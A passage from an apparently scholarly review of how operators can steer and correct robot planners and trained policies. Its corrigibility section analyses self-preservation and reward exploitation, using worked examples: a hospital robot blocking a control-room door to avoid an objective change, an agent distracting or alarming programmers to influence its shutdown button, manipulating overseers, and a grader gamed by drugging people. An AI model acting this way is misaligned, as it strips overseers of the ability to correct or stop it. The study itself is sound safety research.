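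But the robot can only choose among behaviors it has stored. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard guarantee: if at each state the agent takes the action with the best score under any stored policy, it will do at least as well as each of those policies. It may still miss a better route that none of them uses. The stored counts also depend on the building, so if a new door slows the north corridor, the robot needs fresh experience to correct them, whereas a planner needs only a corrected world model.

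The robot also can't respond to preferences that its features don't express. If nothing in φ represents wet floors, no choice of w will make it avoid them. Recent systems reduce this problem by learning the features from data, along with a policy for each possible w. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes such systems as able to produce nearly optimal behavior for many new objectives, with no further learning or planning.

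The user can specify an objective by rating a sample of states, as *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes. A program then finds the weights that best fit the ratings. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the usual least-squares fit recovers the objective exactly if the features can express it. Otherwise, the fit may give the robot a different objective. Suppose the user gives wet floors a low rating, and all the wet floors in the sample are in crowded corridors. The program may then penalize the presence of people, and the robot will avoid crowds but drive through a puddle in an empty corridor. A large remaining error in the fit would be a warning sign, but someone would have to check for it.

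### Guiding a diffusion policy

Many recent robot policies are diffusion policies, which produce a short sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in several steps. Because the policy builds up the sequence gradually, an operator can influence it along the way. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) describes the usual method, which in simplified notation is

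$$A^{k-1}=D(A^{k})-\lambda\,\nabla \ell(A^{k})$$

A^k is the partly denoised action sequence with k steps to go, and D is the policy's ordinary denoising step. The cost function ℓ is lower for actions the operator prefers, and λ sets its weight. Each step therefore makes the actions more like those in the training data and moves them toward a lower cost. The operator can write the cost function after training.

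*DynaGuide* (2025) derives the cost function from pictures of wanted and unwanted outcomes. A separate model predicts where the partly denoised actions would lead and compares that outcome with the pictures. The method predicts and scores outcomes as a planner does, but the policy still proposes the actions.

Guidance works well for choosing between things the policy already does. If a robot learned from people who passed an obstacle on either side, guidance can make it pass on the left, but is unlikely to make it lift an object over the obstacle if nobody in the training data did so. *VG-Steer* (2026) reports from its own experiments that steering changes which actions the policy samples but doesn't supply a missing skill, so better policies gain more from it. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) adds that the operator's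 preference usually has to be expressed as something a program can differentiate or check on samples, which is difficult for complex preferences.

The method is fast enough to correct a policy during use. In VG-Steer, guidance added about 12 milliseconds to a 61-millisecond policy call. On a real robot, the vision system that supports the guidance added another 113 milliseconds per call and took about 30 seconds to set up.

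Ordinary users can learn to steer trained robot policies in minutes. *RoboPrompt* (2026) tested a system for steering with occasional human input. Six first-time users received a five-minute introduction, and each supervised five attempts at inserting bread into a toaster. The robot got about as far with them as with experienced users, and much further than without steering. The experienced users intervened less often because they knew the policy well enough to prevent failures instead of repairing them.

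### Editing internal activations

Another way to steer a trained policy is to change the numbers inside its network while it runs. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with robot policies that are built on language models and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers found internal vectors associated with words for speed or direction, grouped them by meaning, and strengthened a chosen group as the robot moved. This changed the robot's behavior without retraining.

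The method can work for any concept for which researchers find a suitable vector, even if the designers never made it an input. It is harder to foresee how an edit will affect the whole movement. In the pushing example, suppose an edit meant to make the copied policy gentler lowers its first push from 5 to 2. If the edit subtracts 3 from every push, the policy becomes u = 2 − 0.5x and the object stops at 4, which is equivalent to moving the goal there. If it multiplies every push by 0.4, the policy becomes u = 2 − 0.2x and the object approaches 10 slowly, which is equivalent to raising the effort weight.

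Adjusting the edit during the movement could avoid this kind of mistake. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a separate controller to vary the edit's strength over time, with the aim of both producing the desired change and completing the task. An operator who uses it relies on a second trained policy to steer, and that policy has its own training range.

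### Instructions to robot policies

For most people, the easiest way to correct a system is with a sentence. A vision-language-action model accepts sentences as input, as language-model agents do, but a policy can receive an instruction and make little use of it.

*LangForce* (2026) shows how a test can fail to reveal whether a policy follows instructions. The researchers trained one version of a robot policy with instructions and another with camera images alone. Across 24 household tasks, the first succeeded 47.8% of the time and the second 44.6%. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the image alone was usually enough to identify the task. A good score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that an operator could redirect the robot partway through a task.

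A trained policy's tendency to ignore instructions shows up when the scene allows several tasks. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gave robot policies new instructions in familiar scenes, and all of the policies did poorly, tending to carry out the task they had learned for that scene. The paper proposes computing one action with the instruction and another without it while the policy is in use, then combining them so that the instruction has more influence.

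Better training data also makes trained policies easier to steer. *CAST* (2025) adds examples of what the robot could have done differently in the same scene, each with a matching instruction, so that the image alone no longer determines the right action. On manipulation tasks with distracting objects, a policy trained this way succeeded twice as often as an otherwise identical policy trained on the original labels. Some of the failure to follow instructions comes from the training data, not from the lack of a planner.

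Corrections are often about how to do a task, such as "more slowly" or "hold it by the handle". *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested such instructions separately from those about what to do and found a consistent weakness in following them, even in models designed to follow instructions better. The paper suggests that current training teaches models to use the instruction mainly to identify the task. If so, an operator could choose the task fairly reliably but would have little control over how the robot performs it.

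### Requests outside the training range

All of these methods can fail when a request is unlike anything the designers prepared for. An explicit MPC table at least detects some of these cases. The MathWorks controller returns an error and repeats its last action if an input is outside the table's range. A neural network normally returns an action for any input, so the operator may not notice the problem until the robot does something wrong.

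Defenders of trained policies can reply that planners have a similar problem. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the models used to design controllers are rarely exact, and that models learned from limited data always contain some error. A robot whose world model was learned by driving on dry floors will misjudge its braking distance on wet ones, even if the operator's objective is perfect. A planner with a learned final value can also misjudge a new objective, for the same reason a trained policy can.

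The reply is right about unfamiliar situations, but a planner still has an advantage with unfamiliar requests in familiar situations. If the operator in the pushing example raises r to 50, the planner's first push is 10/51, or about 0.2, which is correct even if nobody has used that weight before. A policy trained on weights from 0.5 to 5 might or might not get this right. The policy needs both the situation and the request to resemble its training, while a planner with an accurate model and an up-to-date final value needs only a familiar situation. This difference matters little for an insulin pump, whose designers can list almost every adjustment in advance, but it matters more for a hospital robot, whose operators will keep thinking of new requests.

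## The case that a capable planner is harder to correct

Critics point out that a capable planner may predict a change to its objective and have a reason to prevent it, whereas both views so far assume that the agent leaves an operator's edits alone. They also argue that the harder a planner searches for high-scoring plans, the more likely it is to find one that scores well but is bad. This second problem would remain even if the planner accepted every correction.

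### Why a planner might protect its objective

Suppose the hospital robot gets one point for each delivery of medicine and makes two deliveries an hour. At 10 a.m. it learns that the operator will switch it at noon to carrying linen until 4 p.m. If it allows the switch, it will earn 4 points under its present objective, all before noon. If it first spends half an hour blocking the control room door so that nobody can make the switch, it can make 3 deliveries before noon and 8 after, for 11 points. A planner that looks ahead to 4 p.m., and whose world model covers both the switch and the door, will block the door because that plan scores higher, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

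In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro made the general argument with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it gives a very low score to any plan that ends with someone turning it off. It also gives low scores to plans in which someone replaces its objective, for the same reason. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies "drives" because they appear unless designers counteract them.

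Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. For example, an agent might benefit from visibly adopting a taste for revenge, because this would deter others from harming it. But he expected capable systems to look for ways around most barriers. If designers gave an agent an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second agent without the aversion.

The argument applies to systems that choose actions by their predicted results, so it would also cover a trained network with a search inside it, like the one Wentworth hoped to retarget. It does not cover every planner, however. The Nav2 controller can't protect its objective, because it predicts only the robot's own movement over the next few seconds and chooses only how to drive.

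### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

An obvious remedy is to give the agent points for shutting down when someone asks. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, showed why this is hard to get right. They wanted an objective for an agent with a shutdown button that would meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
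3. It has no reason to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective.

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Say that normal operation is worth 10 points and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent does nothing about it. The agent can also distract them, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. Either trick reduces the value of normal operation from 10 to 9. The agent's expected score then depends on the points it gets for shutting down:

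| Points for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Distract the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent distracts the programmers if it gets no points for shutdown, and alarms them, perhaps by doing something harmful, if it gets 20. It leaves the button alone only if the reward for shutdown is between 7.75 and 10.25 points. If it loses 0.1 points instead of 1 for distracting or alarming them, that range shrinks to about 9.78 to 10.03. The right reward can also change. If the agent wins a lottery and normal operation becomes worth 30 points, a reward of 10 is far too low.

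Stuart Armstrong proposed recalculating the payment so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyzed, the agent maximizes

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{without a press}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{after a press}\end{cases}\qquad f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press},a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press},a]$$

Here U_N is the normal objective, U_S rewards shutting down, and a is the agent's first action. The agent will no longer give up any of its normal objective to make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely, but it also won't give up any to keep the button working. For example, if it writes software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button takes slightly more time, it will leave that feature out.

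The formula also rewards an agent for pressing its own shutdown button after a bad outcome. Suppose the normal objective gives 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The formula then gives 10 points after a press as well, so the agent builds the arm. On a larger scale, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

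*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent escaped control and reached its own off-button, it would press it. The agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this problem is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, Vincent Conitzer has also proposed an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off.

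Another idea is to penalize deception and tampering. Soares and colleagues object that an agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will look for ways to do so that the written definition of deception doesn't cover.

### Plans that exploit the objective

Suppose one plan in a million contains a trick that makes it score far above its real worth. A planner that compares 10 plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. A planner that compares 10 million will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because it has the highest score. The danger comes from rare, large errors like this. Small errors matter less, because a harder search also finds plans that really are better.

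Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected in 2022 to designs in which one part of an agent proposes plans, another part grades them, and the agent aims to find the plan with the highest grade. Turner compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first, both do their schoolwork. As the second child understands his mother better, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and that spending time near the teacher earns him a higher rating. If he became much smarter than her, he might find an argument, or even a pattern of scribbles, that she would rate absurdly high. He would still be pursuing the aim she gave him, but his behavior would no longer have anything to do with schoolwork.

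A cleverer grader might not help, because the planner can tailor its proposals to that grader's weaknesses. Turner's objection is strongest against an agent that searches a huge range of plans for the best score, which is what a very capable version of LeCun's planner would do. He was not objecting to all planning. Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the best is not searching for flaws in their own judgment, and their mistakes will usually be small. He also did not object to using grades in training, where they shape an agent's behavior without necessarily making high grades its aim.

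Byrnes makes both the goal-preservation and exploitation arguments against LeCun's intrinsic cost, which is the hard-wired part of the objective. LeCun suggested that it could include hunger, pain and curiosity. If a low battery raises this cost and a robot predicts that people might not recharge it, the robot has a reason to secure its own power supply, perhaps by manipulating them. Removing the hunger term would not fix this, because many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid interference.

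LeCun hoped that other terms, such as a reward for seeing people happy, would make the agent kind. He described them only briefly, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers might build one. People could label video frames by whether the humans in them are joyful, in pain or praising the robot, and a network could learn to predict the labels. The robot could then score highly by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin drips, so that they thanked it deliriously. It could also edit films of happy people until some odd texture sharply raised the network's score.

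The part of LeCun's agent that estimates future costs has the same weakness. An agent that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in its training, and it will favor those whose costs it greatly underestimates. Byrnes claims only that LeCun has given no strong reason to expect these failures not to happen, not that any of them is certain.

### Why fixing each failure may not be enough

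An operator who rules out each bad plan may still not get the intended behavior, because the planner can find another bad plan. Suppose the hospital robot loses 5 points for each person its camera sees in the corridor. It finds that sounding its alarm clears the corridor, so the operator bans the alarm. The ban takes effect at once, as advocates of planning say it should, but the robot then turns its camera to the wall and counts nobody.

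The number of corrections needed depends on how many bad plans score above the best acceptable one. If there is one such plan in every 1,000 the robot compares, a planner that compares 1,000 plans needs about one correction, while a planner that compares a million may need about 1,000. A good correction can rule out a whole class of bad plans, such as every plan that blocks the camera. But a faster computer or a longer planning horizon adds new plans to the search, and a correction can also be flawed, like the cap on the pushing agent that still allowed a hard push backward.

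Correcting a planner after each failure works best when its bad plans fall into a few recognizable classes and its failures are visible, minor and reversible. A robot that turns its camera to the wall meets these conditions fairly well. The conditions don't hold if a bad plan hides its results from the operator or prevents the next edit. In those cases, exploitation and goal preservation make each other worse.

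Defenders of LeCun's design can answer that engineers will refine the guardrails through building and testing, as they do with other machines. LeCun's response to the Hugging Face break-in fits this approach, since he blamed sandboxes and oversight, which engineers can improve. Byrnes anticipated the reply that his objection was just one of many details to work out. He compared building powerful AI to engineering a new intelligent species, a project he thinks researchers should stop until they know how to make the species care about people or stay under human control. The comparison is persuasive for agents that could escape correction, but refining the guardrails is probably enough for a robot that chooses between two corridors.

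### Short horizons and changing goals

A planner has little reason to protect its objective if it doesn't look far enough ahead to see the effects of a change. For example, a hospital robot that plans only one hour ahead would make two deliveries in that hour rather than make one and block a door to prevent a later change to its objective.

The robot with the one-hour horizon will also block the door if its final value correctly estimates that a blocked door leads to 8 more deliveries in the afternoon. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive only if the final value leaves out the effects of changing the objective. Shortening the horizon also makes the robot worse at tasks that need long plans.

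Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether a rational agent has to preserve its goal. They see nothing irrational in giving up a goal, because an agent that does so and then fails to achieve it hasn't failed at any goal it still has. One critic replied that the mistake comes earlier, when the agent still has the goal and chooses something that will prevent it from being achieved.

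Another reader, in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, gave an example that helps apply the disagreement to a planner. Two actions each produce 10 paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only the next batch of paperclips has no preference between them, while an agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make avoids the change. So whether a planner with a written objective avoids such a change depends on what its designers told it to add up. They could have it score each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment, but it might then switch to a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

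### Uncertainty and the off-switch game

An agent might also accept correction because it isn't sure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure how good its plan is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

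Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 6 points on average, because a good plan goes ahead and a bad one doesn't. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch working because it can learn from the person's decision.

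But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability p, waiting is worth 6 − 10p points, so the robot should wait only if p is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 points and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10p, so it should wait only if p is below 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A very confident robot may treat a competent adult operator the same way.

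*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain will defer so often that it is of little use. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, in which the agent learns from its rewards when to act alone and when to ask.

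Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty does not fix a mistake in the goal itself. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and to learn what satisfies them. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will welcome information about that. But it will still resist if someone tries to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot tries to serve the person's real preferences and treats the person's decision as evidence about them, and designers would have to make both assumptions true.

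*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. "Non-Archimedean" means some values outrank others by more than any finite amount, so no number of completed tasks could outweigh a stop command. *The Law of Stop* warns that such a strict ranking works only if the agent's surroundings can cope when it stops.

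### Correction as evidence and as a cost

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how worrying the goal-preservation argument is, but they nearly agree on where the main uncertainty lies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) asks whether existing arguments show that people would struggle to shut down an agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that a catastrophe would itself prevent it from achieving many of them.

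Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under fairly modest conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen without a shutdown will try to prevent one. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He argues that an urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes also has a direct reason to obey. His example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when told to. To defend the argument, its supporters would have to show that future agents will be badly mistaken about what people want or largely indifferent to it.

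His reply is strongest for emergencies. When the operator switches the hospital robot from medicine to linen, the robot learns very little about danger from the request. If its only goal is to deliver medicine, it will treat the switch as a loss. Most corrections in ordinary use are of this kind.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, calculates that loss for an agent with what he calls a settled goal. Such an agent sees no benefit in human intervention, either as information about its goal or as a way to catch its mistakes. The possibility of an override therefore lowers the expected value of almost any goal that takes time. An agent with a 5% chance of losing 100 points to an override expects to lose 5 points. Influencing its overseers isn't worthwhile if doing so reduces its score by 6 points, but may be if it reduces the score by 2 points and usually works. The incentive to influence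 them is therefore weak when people rarely have cause to intervene.

Clark argues that even a goal of human welfare doesn't fully remove a planner's incentive to resist correction. Such a goal rules out harming humanity, but an agent might still manipulate the few people who can override it. If 100 overseers serve a million people, the harm to the overseers hardly changes total welfare. The agent would have a reason not to manipulate them if its goal forbade manipulation outright, or if the goal counted unaccountable rule as a harm to everyone.

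An agent that expects people to correct its mistakes can reach the opposite conclusion, that oversight is worth keeping. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common settled goals are. He also reports a weaker general result from Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, which considers agents with randomly chosen desires. Gallow found a bias toward preserving those desires and keeping options open, but no reason to think such an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival.

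### Where the three views part

The three views give different answers to four questions:

- Does a changed objective reach the agent's behavior? A planner responds fully only if everything behind its choices is up to date, and a trained policy only if its designers made the objective an input.
- Can people express what they want and foresee what the agent will do with it? A visible plan should help, but a more capable planner can also find more unexpected ways to satisfy a badly written objective.
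- Does the agent leave corrections alone? Omohundro's argument gives a far-sighted planner a reason to resist them, while uncertainty about the objective, or an expectation of useful advice, gives it a reason to accept them.
- What does steerability cost? Thorstad describes agents that researchers trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they would not resist shutdown. When such an agent can extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins, it does so only half the time, however many coins it gives up.

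## Whether a changed objective reaches behaviour: experiments with learned planners

Most of the planners described so far had a correct, hand-written world model. Many recent agents learn their world model, and often a value function, from experience. Experiments since 2020 show that such an agent can respond badly when its objective changes, even if it plans before every action.

### The LoCA test

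The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test measures whether an agent that learns of a change in one place also changes its behavior everywhere else. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues based it on experiments that distinguish planning from habit in people and animals. The agent moves around an area with two end states on opposite sides, T1 and T2. Reaching either one earns a reward and ends the attempt, and nothing else earns anything. The experiment has three phases:

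1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent starts from places all over the area and trains until it performs well.
2. T1 pays only 1, while T2 still pays 2. The agent always starts close to T1, behind a one-way passage, so it never sees the rest of the area.
3. The payments stay as they are, and the agent starts from all over the area again.

In the simplest version, the area is a grid of 25 by 4 squares, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 3%. At that rate, a reward of 4 is worth more than a reward of 2 unless it is at least 23 steps farther away, so the agent should at first head for T1 from almost everywhere. Once T1's reward drops to 1, the agent should, by the same calculation, head for T2 from almost everywhere. It can observe this change only near T1.

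An agent without a world model can't do this. Like the heavily trained rats in the devaluation experiments, it carries on as before, because its stored values for squares it has not revisited still lead it to T1. A planner already has a model of how the squares connect and of the reward at T2, so it can work out the new best route from any square.

The researchers scored each agent by its LoCA regret, which is roughly the amount of training it needs in the last phase before it reliably goes to T2. On the grid, Q-learning, a standard method without a world model, had a regret of about 39,500 steps. A planner that recomputed every square's value from its learned model had a regret of 0, even when it learned slowly or had to cope with irrelevant information, so the test detects planning and not just fast learning.

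They also tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and searches it before each move. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to get up a hill. At its best setting, MuZero had a LoCA regret of about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, which doesn't use a model. MuZero's planning helped, but it still needed fresh experience of places where nothing had changed, which an ideal planner would not have needed.

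### Three planners that learn equally well

Wan and colleagues later turned LoCA into a pass-or-fail test. An agent passes if it learns to act almost optimally from anywhere while training only near T1. They tested three simple planners that keep a table with a value for every square of the grid. At each step, the planner picks one square, uses its learned model to calculate what the best action there would earn, and updates that square's value.

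| Square the planner updates | Steps ahead its model predicts | Learns the original task | Adapts to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any square, at random | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The square the agent is on | 1 | Yes | No |
| Any square, at random | 2 | Yes | No |

The two failed planners mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa did better than either, because it kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. For an operator, the planners' failure is worse than a correction that has no effect, since they stopped doing the old task without starting the new one.

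The planner that updates only its current square spends the whole second phase near T1, so it lowers only the values there. From the middle of the grid, the agent still follows the old values toward T1 until it gets close enough to encounter the lowered ones. MuZero has a similar weakness because it trains its value function partly on stored results of earlier searches, and the results for places far from T1 don't change when T1's reward does.

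The two-step model fails because its predictions depend on the agent's old policy. It takes a square and one action and predicts where the agent will be two steps later, but that also depends on the second action, which the old policy chose during training. Suppose the hospital robot learned such a model while it always turned north at the junction. The model would then predict that driving up to the junction leads into the north corridor. If the operator changed the objective to favor the south corridor, the robot could not predict before reaching the junction that it could also go south from there.

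Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured this effect. When they lengthened a model's predictions from one step to five, the agent's regret on an unchanging task fell from about 43,000 to 35,000 steps, but its LoCA regret rose from 1,700 to 35,000. Engineers who choose a design by how fast it learns one task could therefore pick the one hardest to redirect.

### Old data and forgetting

Wan and colleagues also tested two agents whose world models are neural networks that work from images. PlaNet searches for a new plan as it acts and has no value function that could go out of date. DreamerV2 uses its world model to train a policy on imagined experience, so it plans during training and not before each action. Each controlled a simulated two-jointed arm that could reach for either of two targets, and neither adapted to the changed objective.

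The problem was in the part of the world model that predicts rewards. Both agents trained this network on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the buffer was large, it still contained many old visits to T1 with a reward of 4, so the network kept predicting too high a reward there. If the researchers emptied the buffer when the reward changed, the network learned the new reward at T1 but lost its correct predictions for the rest of the area, including T2, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

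An agent can fail the test in four ways. It may update values only where it has been, its model may assume the old policy, old data may outweigh the new, or its network may lose information that is still correct. Wan and colleagues avoided all four with a simpler agent that uses linear functions instead of neural networks, but a neural version of the same agent did not adapt.

Two later projects fixed the data problems. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changed how the replay buffer discards experience. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest entry when it is full. This one deletes the oldest entry from the neighborhood of the incoming entry, so new visits to T1 replace old visits to T1 and data from elsewhere is kept. A separate network, trained at the start, determines which states are neighbors.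 With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed the test. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, down from about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the agent separate reward predictors for different parts of the area. When a reward didn't fit what the agent had seen, the agent deleted the old data for that part and retrained only that predictor. This worked faster than local forgetting, and it also worked when the rewards varied at random and when the ground around T1 became slippery. A single model with three reward predictors needed about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent, while three complete models needed three times as much.

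These repairs show that a neural planner can pass the LoCA test, but only on small problems. The arm needed about 25 actions to reach a target, and random movement was enough to explore the area. The partial models divide the area by reward, which suits a test with two rewarding places better than a hospital where many things matter a little. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a 2026 survey, cautions that LoCA tests only a narrow, local change in reward, so passing it doesn't show that an agent can revise its knowledge selectively in general.

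### What MuZero's model learns

Even with fresh data, a planner needs good predictions for actions it has rarely taken, because a new objective may call for them. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three games and compared the rewards their models predicted with the rewards the games gave. The comparison covered every possible sequence of four moves, or eight in the simplest game. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the rewards.

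MuZero normally focuses its search on moves to which a trained policy network gives high probability. When the researchers then removed this guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole, the simplest game, it worked to some extent, but much less well than search with a perfect model.

The policy's suggestions therefore save time and also keep the search among moves that the model predicts well. This helps on the original task but would be a handicap if the objective changed, because the search would either stay close to the old behaviour or rely on poor predictions. He and colleagues did not change the objective, so the handicap is an inference from their results.

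MuZero's training makes the problem worse. The model learns to predict rewards, values and the policy's choices, but it isn't trained to reproduce what the agent sees. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that nothing in such training keeps a model accurate once the policy changes. A model trained this way may also leave out whatever the old objective ignored, such as wet floors if they never affected the hospital robot's score.

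### Editing a written reward

LoCA changes a reward that the agent has to discover, whereas an operator may be able to edit a reward that is written down. Debates about planning often overlook this difference. If the planner reads the reward for T1 from a file, the operator can change it from 4 to 1, and the planner will use the new number in its next plan. Old data can't outweigh the new number, and the agent has no reward prediction to forget. PlaNet might have done much better in such a test, since the failure was in its reward predictions.

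A written reward also has to refer to something in the world model, but learned models usually predict unlabelled numbers. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) make part of the model's state symbolic and let the reward depend only on that part. The agent can then follow a new reward without further experience, as long as the reward is written in the same symbols.

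Even a written edit can fail to change behavior if the planner ends its plans with a value function V that it learned under the old objective. Take a corridor with positions 0 to 10, with T1 at 0 and T2 at 10. The agent moves one position per step, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Under the old payments of 4 and 2, the value of position x is

$$V(x)=\max\left(4\times 0.9^{x},\; 2\times 0.9^{10-x}\right)$$

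The operator changes the written payment for T1 from 4 to 1, but nobody updates V. The agent is at position 5 and plans three steps ahead, so its plans reach neither end. It scores each plan by V at the position where the plan stops, discounted for the delay. Walking left takes it to position 2 and scores 0.9³ × 3.24, or 2.36. Walking right takes it to position 8 and scores 0.9³ × 1.72, or 1.26. The agent goes left, although from position 5 T1 is now worth only 0.59 and T2 is worth 1.18.

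Once T1 is within the horizon, the planner uses the new payment and avoids T1. From position 2, entering T1 scores 0.81, while a three-step plan that ends at position 1 scores 0.9³ × 3.6 = 2.62, because V(1) still includes the old payment of 4. The agent therefore moves back and forth beside T1 and never collects a payment, much like the planners that failed on the grid.

A longer horizon helps less than one might expect. These are the scores from position 5:

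| Horizon | Best plan that stops near T1 | Plan that goes to T2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 1.91 | 1.18 |
| 10 steps | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| 11 steps | 1.02 | 1.18 |

T2 is only five steps away, but the plan that goes there doesn't score best until the horizon reaches 11 steps. With an updated value function V, the agent would choose correctly by looking only one step ahead. An operator who sees a planner staying near its old goal after an edit should suspect an outdated value function before strengthening the edit.

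This design is common. TD-MPC2, a leading planner for simulated robots, scores the end of each plan with a value network. That network learns from the rewards in stored experience (*Beyond Policy Alignment*, 2026). Another network predicts the reward of each step, so to change the objective, an operator would have to replace that network with a written reward and then retrain the value network. Some of the plans TD-MPC2 considers come from a trained policy, which would also reflect the old objective. According to *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), several successors train the policy to copy the planner, which adds another component that a changed objective has to reach.

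### Keeping the value function up to date

Engineers can make the target an input to V, just as they can for a policy. *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control* (2024) did this for a robot whose target speed and turning rate changed as it moved. The robot followed a figure-eight path, and each plan took less than 9 milliseconds to compute. With the same horizon but no learned value, the robot fell at the start of every run. Like a goal-conditioned policy, V may be wrong for targets unlike those in training.

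New constraints depend less on V than new rewards do. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025), an industrial robot arm kept to its hard constraints even in situations V had not been trained on, because the planner enforces them at each predicted step, regardless of the value V assigns to the end of the plan. An outdated V could still lead the arm toward a place where a new limit blocks its way, but the arm would stop before breaking that limit.

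If the agent keeps learning, V and the policy can also catch up by themselves. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) compares how well a planner and a policy keep up with a reward that the agent infers from demonstrations and revises as it trains. While the reward was changing, the policy fell behind the best available plan, especially when the reward changed quickly. The planner stayed closer to that plan. After the reward stopped changing, the policy caught up, while the planner's output drifted away from the best plan it had found.

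This is some of the most direct evidence that planning helps when objectives change often, and that its advantage can disappear when they don't. But the policy could catch up only because it was still training.

### Giving recent planners new goals

Other planners have no learned value function to go out of date. *SAGE* (2026) lists several, including DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2, that represent an image of the goal in the same form as their predictions and choose actions that bring the predictions closer to the goal.

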